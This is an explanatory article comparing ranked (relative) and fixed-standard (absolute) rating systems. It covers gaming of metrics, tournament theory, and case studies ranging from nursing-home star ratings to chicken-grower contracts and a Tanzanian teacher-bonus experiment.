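# Comparative and absolute ratings: when they bring real improvement and when they invite gaming of metrics

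## What is a comparative rating, and how does it differ from an absolute one?

A rating is a score, grade or rank that one party gives another to sum up how well the other does something. Governments rate hospitals, schools and nursing homes. Companies rate their staff and suppliers, customers rate restaurants and sellers, and several organisations now publish grades for the safety practices of AI companies. Raters usually want to inform people's choices and to get the rated party to improve. But a party can often raise its score without improving its work.

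A comparative rating depends on how the other rated parties did, as when a supplier comes third of five or a school lands in the top tenth. An absolute rating depends only on how the party's own result compares with a standard fixed in advance, so a supplier that reaches 75 points passes whatever its rivals score. Green and Rahmani (2021), in *The implications of rating systems on workforce performance*, call the two kinds relative and absolute. Their example of a relative system is the United States Army, which allows only the top 49% of commissioned officers a "Most Qualified" report, the rating that counts most in central promotion decisions. Their example of an absolute system is Adobe's "Check-in", in which supervisors and workers discuss performance against objective standards.

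Educational testers make the same distinction between norm-referenced scores, which compare test takers with one another, and criterion-referenced scores, which compare each test taker with a standard. ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* traces the second idea to a 1963 article by Robert Glaser, a University of Pittsburgh professor who had tested bomber-crew trainees in the Second World War. Glaser doubted that the usual comparative methods suited courses in which the teaching had worked. A ranking puts one trainee last even if all of them can do the job. The same test can be used for both kinds of score. New Learning Online's *Popham on the Types of Test* notes that a school district can take a test built for criterion-referenced use, collect a few years of results and then compare new scores with those of other pupils.

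### The rules, worked on five suppliers

Suppose a buyer scores five suppliers out of 100, giving them 62, 70, 71, 78 and 90, and sets the pass mark at 75. The mean is 74.2 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread around the mean, is 9.4. The table shows how the supplier with 78 is rated under seven rules, first with these scores and then after all five suppliers gain or lose 8 points.

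| Rule | How the buyer works it out | Now (78) | All gain 8 (86) | All lose 8 (70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | One plus the number of suppliers with a higher score | 2nd | 2nd | 2nd |
| Percentile | Share of suppliers with a lower score | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Distance from the mean | (Score − mean) ÷ standard deviation | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Forced distribution | Top 40% get an A, the rest a B | A | A | A |
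| Pass mark | Pass at 75 or more | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Level | Bronze from 60, silver from 75, gold from 85 | Silver | Gold | Bronze |
| Raw score | The score itself | 78 | 86 | 70 |

The first four rules are comparative, so their results stay the same when every supplier's score changes by the same amount. The last three are absolute, and their results all change. If every supplier gains 8 points, the number that pass rises from two to four, and if every supplier loses 8 points, it falls to one. The ranks are the same in both cases.

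Whether the buyer should prefer a ranking or the absolute rules depends on why the scores moved. A ranking protects suppliers from blame for a common shock, which is an influence that shifts all the scores at once, such as a harder test or a bad year. Under the fixed pass mark, a harder test that lowers every score by 8 points raises the number of failures from three to four, and an easier test that adds 8 points lets two more suppliers pass, even though the suppliers themselves haven't changed. But if the whole group really has improved or declined, only the absolute rules show it.

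The two kinds of rule also reward different gains. The supplier on 70 needs 2 more points to take third place and 5 to pass. The supplier on 78 could gain 11 points without changing its rank or whether it passes. The leader could lose 11 points and stay first, or lose 15 and still pass. Economists who study tournaments, schemes that pay by rank, analyze how such margins affect effort.

Ranks also make small differences look large. The suppliers scoring 70 and 71 are one place apart but hardly differ in quality. If each score carries an independent random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the chance that the supplier on 71 is better is only about 59%. A pass mark has the same weakness for scores near it. With the same error, the supplier on 78 has roughly a one in six chance of not deserving its pass.

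Dixon and Hood (2016), in *Ranking Academic Research Performance*, show the problem on a larger scale with an imaginary country that ranks 100 universities' research submissions, gives each quarter of the list a grade from A to D, and pays by grade. They assume errors at least as large as those documented in school league tables. The best submissions can then be clearly distinguished from the worst, but a B can hardly be distinguished from a C, so funding depends partly on chance. When the imaginary ministry gives social impact more weight in the next round, one university rises from fourth of four to second although its work has not changed. An absolute grade built from several weighted measures would shift in the same way, so a buyer who wants to see progress has to keep the weights constant.

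### Mixed forms

Many rating systems in use fall between comparative and absolute. The best way to place one is to ask what can move its cut points, the scores that separate one grade from the next.

In some systems, the score needed for a given rating depends on how rivals perform in the same period. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the American agency that runs public health insurance for older and poorer people, gives nursing homes one to five stars for their inspection results. According to CMS's *Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2026), the best 10% of homes in each state get five stars, the worst 20% get one, and the rest are split equally among two, three and four. CMS recalculates the cut points every month to keep those shares roughly constant. This is a forced distribution, though it looks like a fixed scale to the homes being rated. In August 2026 an inspection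 score of 50, on a scale where higher is worse, earned one star in Alabama and four in California. CMS defends comparing homes within each state as a way to control for differences between states. It keeps the cut points for staffing and quality measures fixed, so the programme includes both comparative and absolute ratings.

A rater can also set the cut points from one year's distribution and keep them fixed in later years. CMS did this with its star ratings for dialysis centres, which clean the blood of patients whose kidneys have failed. According to DaVita (2016), one of the rated companies, the old rule gave five stars to 10% of centres, four to 20%, three to 40%, two to 20% and one to 10%. CMS (2016) replaced this yearly comparison with comparison to a baseline year. CMS's *DFC Star Rating Public Comment Summary Report* records that several respondents to its consultation favoured the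 change because centres could now show improvement over time.

For the five suppliers, freezing the cut point makes a difference only in the second year. In the first, a rule that gives an A to the top 40% picks the suppliers scoring 78 and 90, the same two that pass at 75. If everyone then gains 8 points, four suppliers get an A if the buyer keeps the cut point at 75, but only two do if the buyer recalculates it. A frozen cut point is therefore comparative in origin but absolute in effect, because rivals' results can no longer move it. The drawback is saturation, where nearly everyone holds the top grade and the rating no longer separates them. A rater can then choose a new baseline. In *Planned Changes to DFC Star Rating Methodology*, CMS considered doing so on a fixed schedule, when results met set criteria, or after a yearly review of the distribution.

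*Discontinuous provider response to financial incentives for quality improvement* describes three American states that paid nursing homes a bonus for reaching a threshold. Colorado set the threshold in advance, Georgia used the state average and Oklahoma used the state median. The bonus looks much the same in all three, but homes in Georgia and Oklahoma were less certain of the level they had to reach.

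A buyer might also borrow a benchmark from another industry, for instance by holding software suppliers to the response times of a good parcel company. The suppliers cannot change that figure, so for them it works as an absolute standard. Whether it is fair depends on how similar the two kinds of work are.

Finally, a rater can give points for a party's improvement on last year, again without comparing it with rivals. If all five suppliers gain 8 points, all five earn the same reward, and the weakest has as good a chance as the leader. But a strong year makes it harder to improve the next year. The University of Oxford's *Improving the Understanding and Use of Performance Indicators in Public Sector Management* calls it the ratchet effect when organisations respond by holding back output to keep future targets low.

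### Quality, gaming and noise

Any of these scores can rise for more than one reason, which a simple identity makes explicit:

score = quality + gaming + noise

Quality is what the rater wants to measure. Gaming is the points a party gains by actions that raise the score without raising quality. Noise covers the rest, including a lenient inspector, a lucky sample of cases and any common shock. The rater sees only the total, so when all five suppliers gain 8 points, the buyer cannot tell whether they improved their work, learned the test or took an easier test.

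Ranks depend only on differences between scores, so a change that affects every supplier's score equally does not affect the ranking. This removes the effect of the common shock, but also the effects of shared progress and shared gaming. If all five suppliers inflate their scores by 8 points, four of them clear the fixed mark, but the ranking does not change.

The best-known warning about such scores comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks set targets for the money supply because certain measures of money had moved steadily with national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, especially for the measures the banks had chosen. That year, at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a pattern found in past data tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018),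 in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, cite his paper "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience" as the source. Goodhart meant the line as a joke, according to a first-person account that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018). The account adds that authorities who set a target often also want to show success, and may ignore the regulated party's manipulation of the result. The most quoted wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Strathern (1997), in *'Improving ratings'*, a paper on the auditing of British universities.

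Campbell's law applies more directly to ratings. Campbell (1979) argued in *Assessing the impact of planned social change* that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. He called his evidence mostly anecdotal, but his cases illustrate the main forms of gaming well.

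One form of gaming is to shift effort to what the rater measures. Soviet factories with a target for total weight made their heaviest products, such as the largest nails, while those with a target for the number of items made the smallest. Another form is to choose easy cases. When an employment office rated its staff by how many people they placed in jobs, the staff concentrated on applicants who were easy to place and neglected those who most needed help.

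Parties being rated can also prepare for a test they know in advance. In Texarkana, contractors taught children who had fallen behind and were paid according to the children's gains on an achievement test. They taught the answers to items on the final test until an outside evaluator found out. The contractors replied that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test. Campbell noted that educators still disagreed about coaching on similar items from other tests. The line between learning and gaming is often unclear in this way, and it depends on what the rater wanted the score to measure.

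Misreporting is the most obvious form of gaming, and it is easiest when the rating uses self-reported measures, meaning data supplied by the rated party. Police departments under pressure to solve a larger share of crimes left complaints unrecorded, or recorded them only after solving the case. Some burglars got lighter sentences for confessing to more unsolved burglaries, probably including some they had not committed.

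High scores can mislead even when nobody games them. Manheim and Garrabrant start with a measure that equals the goal plus normally distributed noise. A party with a very high score has probably been both good and lucky, so a rater should expect its quality to be somewhat lower than its score. If quality among the five suppliers also follows a normal curve and the error is again 3 points, the best estimate of quality for the leader, which scored 90, is about 88. With an error of 6 points, the estimate falls to between 83 and 84.

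Much worse can happen if extreme errors are common. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) starts from the same sum and varies the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. If the gap is normally distributed, the harm is slight. If it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, huge gaps are more common than huge differences in quality, and among the top scores a higher score goes with a lower value of the goal. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the earlier paper's assumption that the gap and the goal are independent, and found that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both have thin tails. These are mathematical results, not observations of rated firms, but they suggest that buyers should be most suspicious of the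 top of a table when a few parties can inflate their scores enormously.

### Who acts on a rating

How hard a party works on its quality, or on its score, depends on who will act on the result. A buyer can base payment on it, as the three states did with nursing homes and as the British government does when it funds university research. A regulator can use it to decide whom to inspect or sanction. Customers can go elsewhere. CMS's *Dialysis Facility Quality of Patient Care Star Rating TEP Summary Report* (2026) lists patients and caregivers among the readers of its stars, along with providers and policymakers. Staff may care about a rating because their promotion depends on it, or because they do not want to work for the lowest-ranked organisation. The press turns scores into league tables, sometimes when the rater published no ranks.

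Hood (2007), in *Public Service Management by Numbers*, distinguishes targets and rankings from "intelligence", figures that managers and policymakers use as background information. The same waiting-time figure can be used in all three ways, with very different stakes for the hospital.

Campbell illustrated the importance of stakes with two sets of figures from Chicago. The vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few, yet people distrusted the vote count and trusted the census. He thought they were right, because jobs, money and power had long depended on the votes, while until recently hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions.

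## When does ranking suppliers against each other make them work harder than a fixed standard?

A supplier works harder when the stakes are high and extra work improves its chance of the reward. How much extra work improves that chance depends on the rating rule. Economists have studied this mainly with models of pay by rank. In the simplest of these, a ranking gets more effort than a fixed standard when the suppliers are closely matched and most of the luck in their scores affects them all alike. A well-chosen fixed standard gets more effort when luck affects each supplier separately or one supplier is clearly stronger.

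### A contest between two suppliers

The standard model comes from Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, who wanted to explain, among other things, why a vice-president's salary can triple on the day of promotion to president. Their contestants are workers, but the model fits suppliers too. Two identical suppliers each choose how hard to work without seeing the other's choice. For each of them,

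score = effort + noise

where the noise is luck that averages zero and is independent between the two. The higher score wins a large prize and the lower score a small one, whatever the margin.

Supplier A wins if its lead in effort is larger than its rival's lead in luck. Its chance of winning therefore depends on the effort gap and on how the difference between the two noises is distributed. One more unit of effort raises that chance by roughly the density of the noise difference at the current gap, that is, by how much probability lies close to that value. A adds effort until the cost of one more unit equals the expected prize money it brings. B does the same sum. Since the two are identical, they choose the same effort, the gap is zero, and

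marginal cost of effort = prize gap × density of the noise difference at zero

This condition depends only on the gap between the prizes. If the buyer raises both prizes by the same amount, more suppliers will want to enter the contest, but those already in it will not work harder.

Suppose the noise in each supplier's score is normal with a standard deviation of 5 points, winning is worth 100 more than losing, and the cost of effort is half its square, so the marginal cost equals the effort. The difference between the two suppliers' noise has a standard deviation of 5 × √2, or 7.07, and its density at zero is 0.0564. Each supplier chooses an effort of 100 × 0.0564 = 5.64. If the standard deviation of the noise doubles, effort halves, because luck decides more of the contests.

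Having very little noise causes a different problem. When slightly more effort is enough to win the whole prize, each supplier keeps outdoing the other until one prefers to give up, and there may be no stable pair of effort levels. Lazear and Rosen conclude that contests are feasible only when chance plays a significant part.

### The same prize for reaching a pass mark

Now let the buyer pay the same 100 to any supplier that reaches a pass mark. The rival's luck drops out, and the condition becomes

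marginal cost of effort = bonus × density of the supplier's own score at the pass mark

Effort is highest when the pass mark equals the score the supplier expects to get, because a normal distribution is densest in the middle. The supplier then has an even chance of passing. With a standard deviation of 5, the density at that point is 0.0798 and effort is 7.98. This is √2 times the effort under ranking, where the result also depends on a second supplier's luck.

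The comparison holds for a given prize. A buyer who can change the prize could also get 7.98 from the ranking by raising the gap to 141. Lazear and Rosen show that suppliers who care only about their average income will put in the efficient amount of effort under a ranking, a fixed standard or a payment per unit of output, as long as the buyer sets the amounts correctly. The choice of rule matters more when suppliers dislike risk or when the prize is hard to change, as with a single contract or a limited number of promotions.

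A ranking is also easier to use than a fixed standard when quality is hard to measure. A buyer can often tell which of two consultancy reports is better without having a scale to score them on. Lazear and Rosen observe that firms typically pay salesmen, whose output is easy to count, by the amount they sell, while executives compete for promotion.

### Adding a common shock

Ranking has a clear advantage when common shocks are large, because they leave the ranking unchanged. Suppose a common shock with a standard deviation of 10 points is added to the individual noise. Effort under ranking stays at 5.64. Under the pass mark, the standard deviation of each supplier's score rises to √(25 + 100) = 11.2, the density at the best possible pass mark falls to 0.0357, and effort is at most 3.57.

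| Standard deviation of the common shock | Effort under ranking | Effort under the best pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.64 | 7.98 |
| 5 | 5.64 | 5.64 |
| 10 | 5.64 | 3.57 |

With two identical suppliers and normal noise, then, ranking wins exactly when the common shock has a larger standard deviation than the individual noise.

Green and Stokey (1983), in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, extended the comparison to any number of risk-averse workers and allowed the employer to use any payment based on a worker's own output, not only a pass mark. The best individual contracts beat the best tournament when there is no common shock, but the tournament wins when the common shock is large enough. They explain that a tournament gives each contestant a pass mark that moves at random, namely the rival's score. This helps if the rival's score moves with the contestant's own luck, and otherwise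 it only adds noise.

Their workers may also learn something about the shock before they decide how hard to work. This doesn't change effort in a tournament, since everyone's score moves together, but it can change effort a lot under a pass mark. If the buyer in the example sets the mark at 7.98, for an average year, and the suppliers learn in advance that conditions will lower their scores by 10 points, they see almost no chance of passing and their effort drops to about 0.01. If they learn that conditions will add 10 points, their effort drops to 3.93, because they will probably pass anyway.

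Ranking also draws more effort from suppliers as the group grows. If half the suppliers win the prize, effort rises from 5.64 with two suppliers to 6.63 with four, and approaches 7.98 in very large groups. The middle score of a large group reflects the common shock but hardly any individual luck, so it works like a pass mark perfectly adjusted to the season. Green and Stokey prove more generally that, for any given common shock, a tournament with enough contestants beats individual contracts, and the employer does as well as one who could observe the shock directly.

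Effort also depends on the share of suppliers who win. In the example, when only the top 10% of a very large group win the 100, effort is 3.51, less than half of what it is when the top 50% win. With so few winners, most suppliers are too far from the cutoff for a little extra work to change their result.

### When the suppliers are unequal

All these results assume equally good suppliers. Suppose instead that one starts with a known lead, perhaps from better equipment, but both still have the same cost of effort. Their incentives now depend on the density at the size of the lead, which is lower. Because it is lower by the same amount for both, the leader and the follower reduce their effort equally.

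| Head start (points) | Effort by each supplier | Follower's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.64 | 50% |
| 5 | 4.39 | 24% |
| 10 | 2.08 | 8% |
| 15 | 0.59 | 2% |

A pass mark produces more effort than ranking when there is a 15-point gap between the suppliers. If the buyer sets the mark correctly for the weaker supplier and there is no common shock, the weaker supplier's effort is 7.98 and the stronger one's is 1.73. With the common shock of 10 points, the efforts are 3.57 and 1.78, both well above the 0.59 under ranking. The rule that ranking produces more effort when shared luck exceeds individual luck therefore applies only to suppliers who are close in quality.

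A buyer can try to make the contest close again by giving the weaker supplier a handicap. Here, 15 extra points restore both efforts to 5.64. Lazear and Rosen show that suitable handicaps let unequal workers compete efficiently if everyone knows their abilities in advance. But a supplier may hold back this year to earn a more generous handicap next year. The buyer can also sort suppliers into leagues. Lazear and Rosen find that contestants will not sort themselves, because the weaker ones also prefer the top league, where the prizes are higher. They propose that the organiser use past results and credentials to decide who may enter.

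Rankings also work less well when suppliers can talk to each other. If both suppliers in the equal contest agree to make no effort, each still wins half the time and saves an effort cost of about 16. Either could then gain about 14 by secretly breaking the agreement, so they need to trust each other or be able to punish cheating, which is more likely among a few suppliers who compete year after year. Lazear and Rosen assume there is no collusion, but field studies have found workers holding back when their effort lowered colleagues' pay. A ranked supplier may also gain from harming a rival. Under a fixed standard, a supplier's chance of passing does not depend on what the others do, so it gains nothing from either tactic.

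### When the pass mark is in the wrong place

The figure of 7.98 depends on the buyer knowing what score to expect. With no common shock, the pass mark in the example gets more effort than the ranking only if it is between about 1.5 and 9.8, so there is much less room for error above 7.98 than below it. Raising the mark from 7.98 to 10 cuts effort to 2.97, and raising it to 15 cuts effort to below 0.1. A higher mark lowers the supplier's chance of passing, which makes effort less worthwhile, so the supplier does less and its chance falls further.

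A pass mark that is right today can also become too low. Suppose better technology adds 10 points to what every supplier scores without effort, and the buyer leaves the mark unchanged. Effort falls to 3.93, and 88% of suppliers pass. With a 20-point gain, effort falls to 0.37, and more than 99% pass. When almost all suppliers pass, the rating motivates them less and gives the buyer less information. A ranking avoids this as long as the suppliers improve together, because the score needed to win rises with them.

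A buyer can reduce the risk of setting a standard at the wrong level by setting several. Huesmann, Ndiaye and colleagues (2024), in *How the Design of Ranking Systems and Ability Affect Physician Effort*, tested this with 112 hospital physicians and 240 medical students. In abstract health care tasks, more effort left participants worse off but improved patients' results. Three fixed thresholds separated the four possible results, and the researchers varied which thresholds marked a new rank. Participants knew that colleagues would see their rank under one of the systems at the end, and no money depended on it. Although the researchers call these ranking systems, the thresholds did not depend on how anyone else did, so the findings apply mainly to the design of absolute levels.

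A new threshold raised effort only among people able to reach it. With a single high threshold that only the abler participants could meet, average effort was about 13% lower than with no feedback. With all three thresholds, it was about 5% higher. The abler participants accounted for this gain, as no system got the less able to work harder than they had without feedback. The participants made simplified decisions in small teams, and a company with a contract at stake may react more strongly. But the results match the model on the main point, that a high bar on its own discourages those who cannot reach it.

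### When nobody knows who is ahead

The head start in the example discourages both suppliers because both know about it. In Green and Rahmani's model, workers know their own ability but only the general spread of their rivals'. Performance is ability plus the gain from effort, and luck plays no part. Under a fixed standard, the workers fall into three groups. The five suppliers can illustrate these groups if their scores of 62, 70, 71, 78 and 90 are treated as abilities, the pass mark is 75 and the bonus is worth 40. I also assume, as reasonable values, that each unit of effort costs 20 and that the gain in points is ten times the natural logarithm of one plus effort. The suppliers on 70 and 71 each do just enough to reach 75, at costs of 13 and 10. The supplier on 62 does nothing because it would have to spend 53 to win 40, and those on 78 and 90 do nothing because they already pass.

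Under a ranking, even the most able worker in this model makes some effort, since a less able rival might overtake them by working harder. Nearly all the weaker workers try a little too. The people in the middle may do less than they would under a fixed standard, where they know exactly what they need. Green and Rahmani find that the two rules motivate different people, and that which one gets more effort from the whole group depends on the numbers used in the model.

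A simulation of 1,000 cases, with values based on US Army majors competing for promotion, compared total performance under ranking and under a fixed standard. The standard was set so that both rules would give out the same expected number of high ratings. Ranking produced higher total performance in 92.5% of cases, by about 8.6% on average where it won. Groups averaged 16 members where ranking won and 6 where the fixed standard won. In groups of fewer than 10, the fixed standard won 22.7% of the time, and more than 40% of the Army's actual rating groups for majors are that small. The workers were better off under the fixed standard in every case, because they spent less total effort to get the same expected number of high ratings.

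Green and Rahmani's officers are simulated. The model has no common shocks, and ranking has the advantage because the officers are uncertain about their rivals. A buyer who publishes the same ranking every year will gradually remove that uncertainty, and a supplier that has come first five times in a row is closer to the head-start example than to these officers. The result therefore applies better to a large group with changing membership than to a buyer with three long-standing suppliers.

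### Paying by distance from the average

A rank discards the distances between scores, which is why effort collapses when one contestant is far ahead. A buyer can also compare suppliers without ranking them. Bengt Holmström studied such schemes in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). According to Green and Stokey's summary, the group's average output can contain all the information in the scores about a shock common to all workers, whether the shock adds to output or multiplies it. The best contract can then depend only on the worker's own output and the group average.

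In the two-supplier example, the buyer could pay a supplier 5.64 for every point by which it beats the other and deduct 5.64 for every point by which it falls short. The common shock still cancels out. Each extra point is worth 5.64 to a supplier whether it is 15 points ahead or 15 behind, so both choose an effort of 5.64. The leader also has a reason to extend its lead, which it lacks when the prize depends on rank alone.

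Andrei Shleifer applied a similar idea to regulated monopolies in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985). A regulator that lets a local monopoly charge whatever its service costs gives it no reason to save money. Shleifer's regulator instead bases each firm's price on the average cost of comparable firms elsewhere, so the firms compete on cost even though they serve different customers. If three water companies have unit costs of 40, 50 and 60, the first may charge 55, the average of the other two. If it cuts its cost to 38, it can still charge 55 and keep the saving, while the other two must each lower their price by 1.

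The scheme depends on the firms being comparable. A company that serves scattered mountain villages will have higher costs however well it is run. Shleifer therefore proposed adjusting the yardstick statistically for differences that the regulator can observe and the firm cannot change. He also recognised that firms could defeat the scheme by agreeing to keep their costs high.

### Chicken farmers as ranked suppliers

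American chicken companies have long compared their suppliers in this way. Pilgrim's Pride, Mountaire Farms and others contract with farmers to raise chickens for meat. As Popular Information's *Massive giveaway to Trump donors buried in obscure government document* describes the system, the company supplies the birds, feed and veterinary care and dictates the production methods. It then compares the farmers on how efficiently their flocks turn feed into weight. Deductions from the less efficient farmers' fees in effect fund bonuses for the more efficient ones.

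The case for comparing growers rests on common shocks, such as a heat wave or a poor batch of feed sent to every farm. These lower everyone's results, so a fixed efficiency standard would cut everyone's pay. Charles Knoeber and Walter Thurman tested tournament theory on growers' records in *Testing the Theory of Tournaments* (1994) and found that it broadly fitted. As the model predicts, performance did not change when the general level of pay changed but the differences between prizes stayed the same. Abler growers took fewer risks. The companies also tried to limit contests between unequal growers by handicapping them or keeping them apart. These findings support the model's predictions about how growers respond, but they do not establish that growers are better off or that they would have worked less under a fixed standard.

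The growers' main complaint is that the company controls many of the things that decide who wins. If one farm gets weaker chicks than another, the comparison does not cancel out the difference. In the two-supplier example, adding random differences in inputs with a standard deviation of 5 points to the existing noise would reduce effort from 5.64 to 3.99. When a grower can see on delivery that its chicks are weak, the effect is like giving its rivals a head start. The Rural Advancement Foundation International, a farm advocacy group quoted by Popular Information, regards the system as a way for companies to stabilise their own costs and pass as much risk as possible to the growers. Both accounts are partly right, since the comparison protects growers from shared bad luck but not from bad luck in what the company delivers.

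The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) addressed these complaints in a rule dated 16 January 2025. According to a later notice in the Federal Register (2026), the rule forbids companies from cutting a grower's pay because of the grower's ranking. It presumes a legal violation when payments based on ranking exceed a set threshold in a year. Companies must also design and run their comparisons fairly and document how they do so, and must disclose more when they ask growers to invest in their farms.

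The tournament model suggests that banning deductions would do little to incentives by itself. A base fee of 50 with a bonus or deduction of 50 gives the same prize gap as a base fee of zero with a bonus of 100, so a company could rewrite its contracts without changing the incentives. The limit on ranking-based payments would prevent this because it restricts the gap itself, and therefore the effort the ranking can produce. The duty of fair comparison could increase effort by removing some of the noise from unequal inputs.

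Nobody has measured the net effect. USDA's Agricultural Marketing Service argues in the Federal Register notice that existing research, including work by Knoeber and Thurman, does not address how growers would respond if companies could no longer make deductions and had to limit variation in performance pay. Supporters of the rule point to a court settlement with Cargill that already requires similar limits on performance pay and ends reductions in base pay. The agency replies that the settlement has no equivalent of the rule's duty of fair comparison or investment disclosures, and that one company's operations are a poor guide to the whole industry.

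The rule was due to take effect on 1 July 2026, but a month earlier the agency postponed it to 31 December 2027. The agency cited encouragement from Congress, the significant costs it expected, and unresolved legal and policy issues. Of more than 2,800 comments on the postponement, about 2,700 opposed it, most of them form letters, and about a dozen supported it. Growers' organisations were among the opponents, while the supporters included a large poultry company and two trade associations.

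In July 2026 the government announced plans to withdraw some of the protections, but press accounts differ on whether the payment rule is among them. Wicks, in *Three Biden-era competition rules marked for rescission under Trump Administration's regulatory agenda*, reports three rules due for withdrawal, and The New Lede's *USDA to remove rules protecting livestock farmers from discrimination and deception* names the payment rule as one of the three. Inklebarger (2026), in *Watchdog group blasts USDA move to roll back poultry and livestock protections*, counts only two and describes the payment rule as delayed. USDA intended to begin the withdrawals with formal proposals in July and October, according to Common Dreams' *'A Slap in the Face'*. The National Chicken Council, which represents the companies, strongly supported the plans (DRGNews, *National Chicken Council supports federal deregulatory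 efforts*, 2026).

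## What happened when both kinds of rating were tried?

Several employers and public agencies have used both a ranking and a fixed standard for the same kind of work, and neither has consistently worked better. The cleanest comparison comes from Tanzanian primary schools, where researchers assigned the two schemes at random. In most other cases the rule changed partway through, so other changes in the same period might also explain the result.

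### Teachers in Tanzania

Mbiti, Romero and Schipper (2023), in *Designing Effective Teacher Performance Pay Programs*, compared two ways of paying bonuses to teachers in a nationally representative sample of 180 public primary schools. They randomly assigned 60 schools to a tournament, 60 to a scheme with fixed proficiency levels and 60 to no bonus. Twaweza, an East African civil society organisation, ran both schemes in 2015 and 2016 for teachers of the first three grades. Each scheme had about $3 of prize money per pupil, and the average bonus was about half a month's pay. Teachers in all three groups received a report on each pupil's starting level, so the reports alone cannot explain the differences between the groups.

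The tournament was a version of pay-for-percentile, which the economists Gadi Barlevy and Derek Neal set out in 2012. If a school authority ranks teachers by their pupils' final scores, teachers whose pupils started the year well prepared have an advantage. Pay-for-percentile removes most of this advantage by comparing each pupil only with pupils who began the year at a similar level.

The organisers sort pupils into groups by their scores from the previous year, then rank them within each group at the end of the year. A teacher earns 99 points for a pupil in the top 1% of a group, none for a pupil in the bottom 1%, and points in proportion for everyone in between. A point is worth the same money in every group, so a teacher can earn as much from a weak reader as from a strong one if each does better than pupils with similar earlier scores. In the first year of the Tanzanian scheme, a pupil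 in the top 1% earned the teacher $1.77 per subject and a pupil in the middle earned $0.89. Pupils who missed the final test counted as last in their group, so teachers had no reason to keep weak pupils away. Twaweza explained the idea to teachers by comparing it to holding separate footraces for fast and slow runners.

The other scheme, called Levels, paid teachers for each skill a pupil had mastered by the end of the year. The skills followed the national curriculum. In first-grade mathematics they ranged from counting to subtraction, and by third grade they included division. Teachers generally earned more for harder skills. Mbiti and colleagues used several thresholds because a single pass mark can lead teachers to concentrate on the pupils just below it.

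The results did not bear out economic theory, which favoured the pay-for-percentile tournament. Barlevy and Neal had shown that under certain conditions pay-for-percentile gets teachers to put in the socially best amount of effort, and Mbiti and colleagues had predicted from simulations that it would produce more total effort than Levels. The table gives each scheme's effect on a combined mathematics and Kiswahili score, in standard deviations, compared with schools that had no bonus. All pupils took the paid test, which decided the bonuses. A sample also took a similar test on which no money depended.

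| Scheme | Paid test, year 1 | Paid test, year 2 | Unpaid test, year 1 | Unpaid test, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay-for-percentile | 0.059 | 0.13 | −0.027 | 0.041 |
| Levels | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.057 | 0.095 |

A gain of 0.22 standard deviations would move a pupil from the middle of the comparison group to about the 59th percentile, and a gain of 0.13 would move the same pupil to about the 55th.

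Levels did better in all four columns, but the evidence for a real difference is modest. In the second year, Levels led by 0.096 standard deviations on the paid test, and a gap at least that large would turn up about one time in ten if the schemes worked equally well. The lead on the unpaid test was 0.053 and could easily have been due to chance. Mbiti, Romero and Schipper (2019) described Levels as more effective in their working paper, but in the published article they claimed only that it did at least as well as the tournament.

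The difference in cost is clearer. Levels cost $7.23 per pupil a year and pay-for-percentile cost $8.73, because pay-for-percentile also needs a test at the start to form the groups. On the paid test, Levels produced 3.04 standard deviations of learning per $100 and pay-for-percentile produced 1.48. On the unpaid test, the figures were about 1.3 and 0.5.

In the second year, pupils gained about equally across the whole range of starting scores under both schemes, and scores did not bunch around the Levels thresholds. There was no sign that teachers were neglecting pupils far from a threshold, which is the usual worry about fixed levels. In the first year, teachers under both schemes had concentrated on the best pupils, more so in the tournament, which in theory should have been the fairer scheme. In a later note on the Tanzanian programme, Schipper, Mbiti and Romero (2022) also reported no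 systematic difference in its effects by pupils' starting scores.

Grade repetition was also 3.3 percentage points lower in Levels schools than in schools without bonuses, where the rate was 14%. The tournament made no clear difference to repetition. Science scores did not fall under either scheme, although teachers earned no bonus for them.

### Why the tournament did no better

One likely reason is that Levels gave teachers a clearer idea of what to do. A teacher who learns that a pupil cannot subtract knows what to teach next. In the tournament, a teacher had to guess how much the pupil needed to learn to overtake unknown pupils elsewhere in the country. Before the bonuses came, tournament teachers expected to earn 18% less than Levels teachers did, even though the two schemes had equal budgets per pupil. Both groups were far too optimistic, expecting about twice the average bonus, and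 around 80% thought they would be among the top earners in their district.

Misunderstanding of the rules is a less likely explanation, because Twaweza spent extra time teaching the rules, and over 90% of tournament teachers knew that a pupil who finished top of a weak group would earn them more than one who finished low in a strong group.

Experience with bonuses mattered more. Some of the schools had taken part in an earlier experiment that paid teachers for pupils who passed a single threshold. Where most teachers lacked that experience, the tournament had no positive effect on the paid test in its first year and an effect of 0.08 standard deviations in its second. Where at least half had it, the effect was 0.17 in both years. This suggests that a school authority should not judge a tournament by its first year. But by the second year Levels led the tournament by 0.12 standard deviations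 in both groups, so unfamiliarity with bonuses can't account for the whole gap. The earlier experiment used a threshold, though, so it may have been better practice for Levels than for the tournament.

The sorting of pupils was also imperfect. First-graders had no earlier scores, so the organisers grouped them by their school's past results, and about a fifth of pupils went into groups for those whose starting level was unknown. When Mbiti and colleagues left out the first grade, where the sorting was crudest, their results were much the same.

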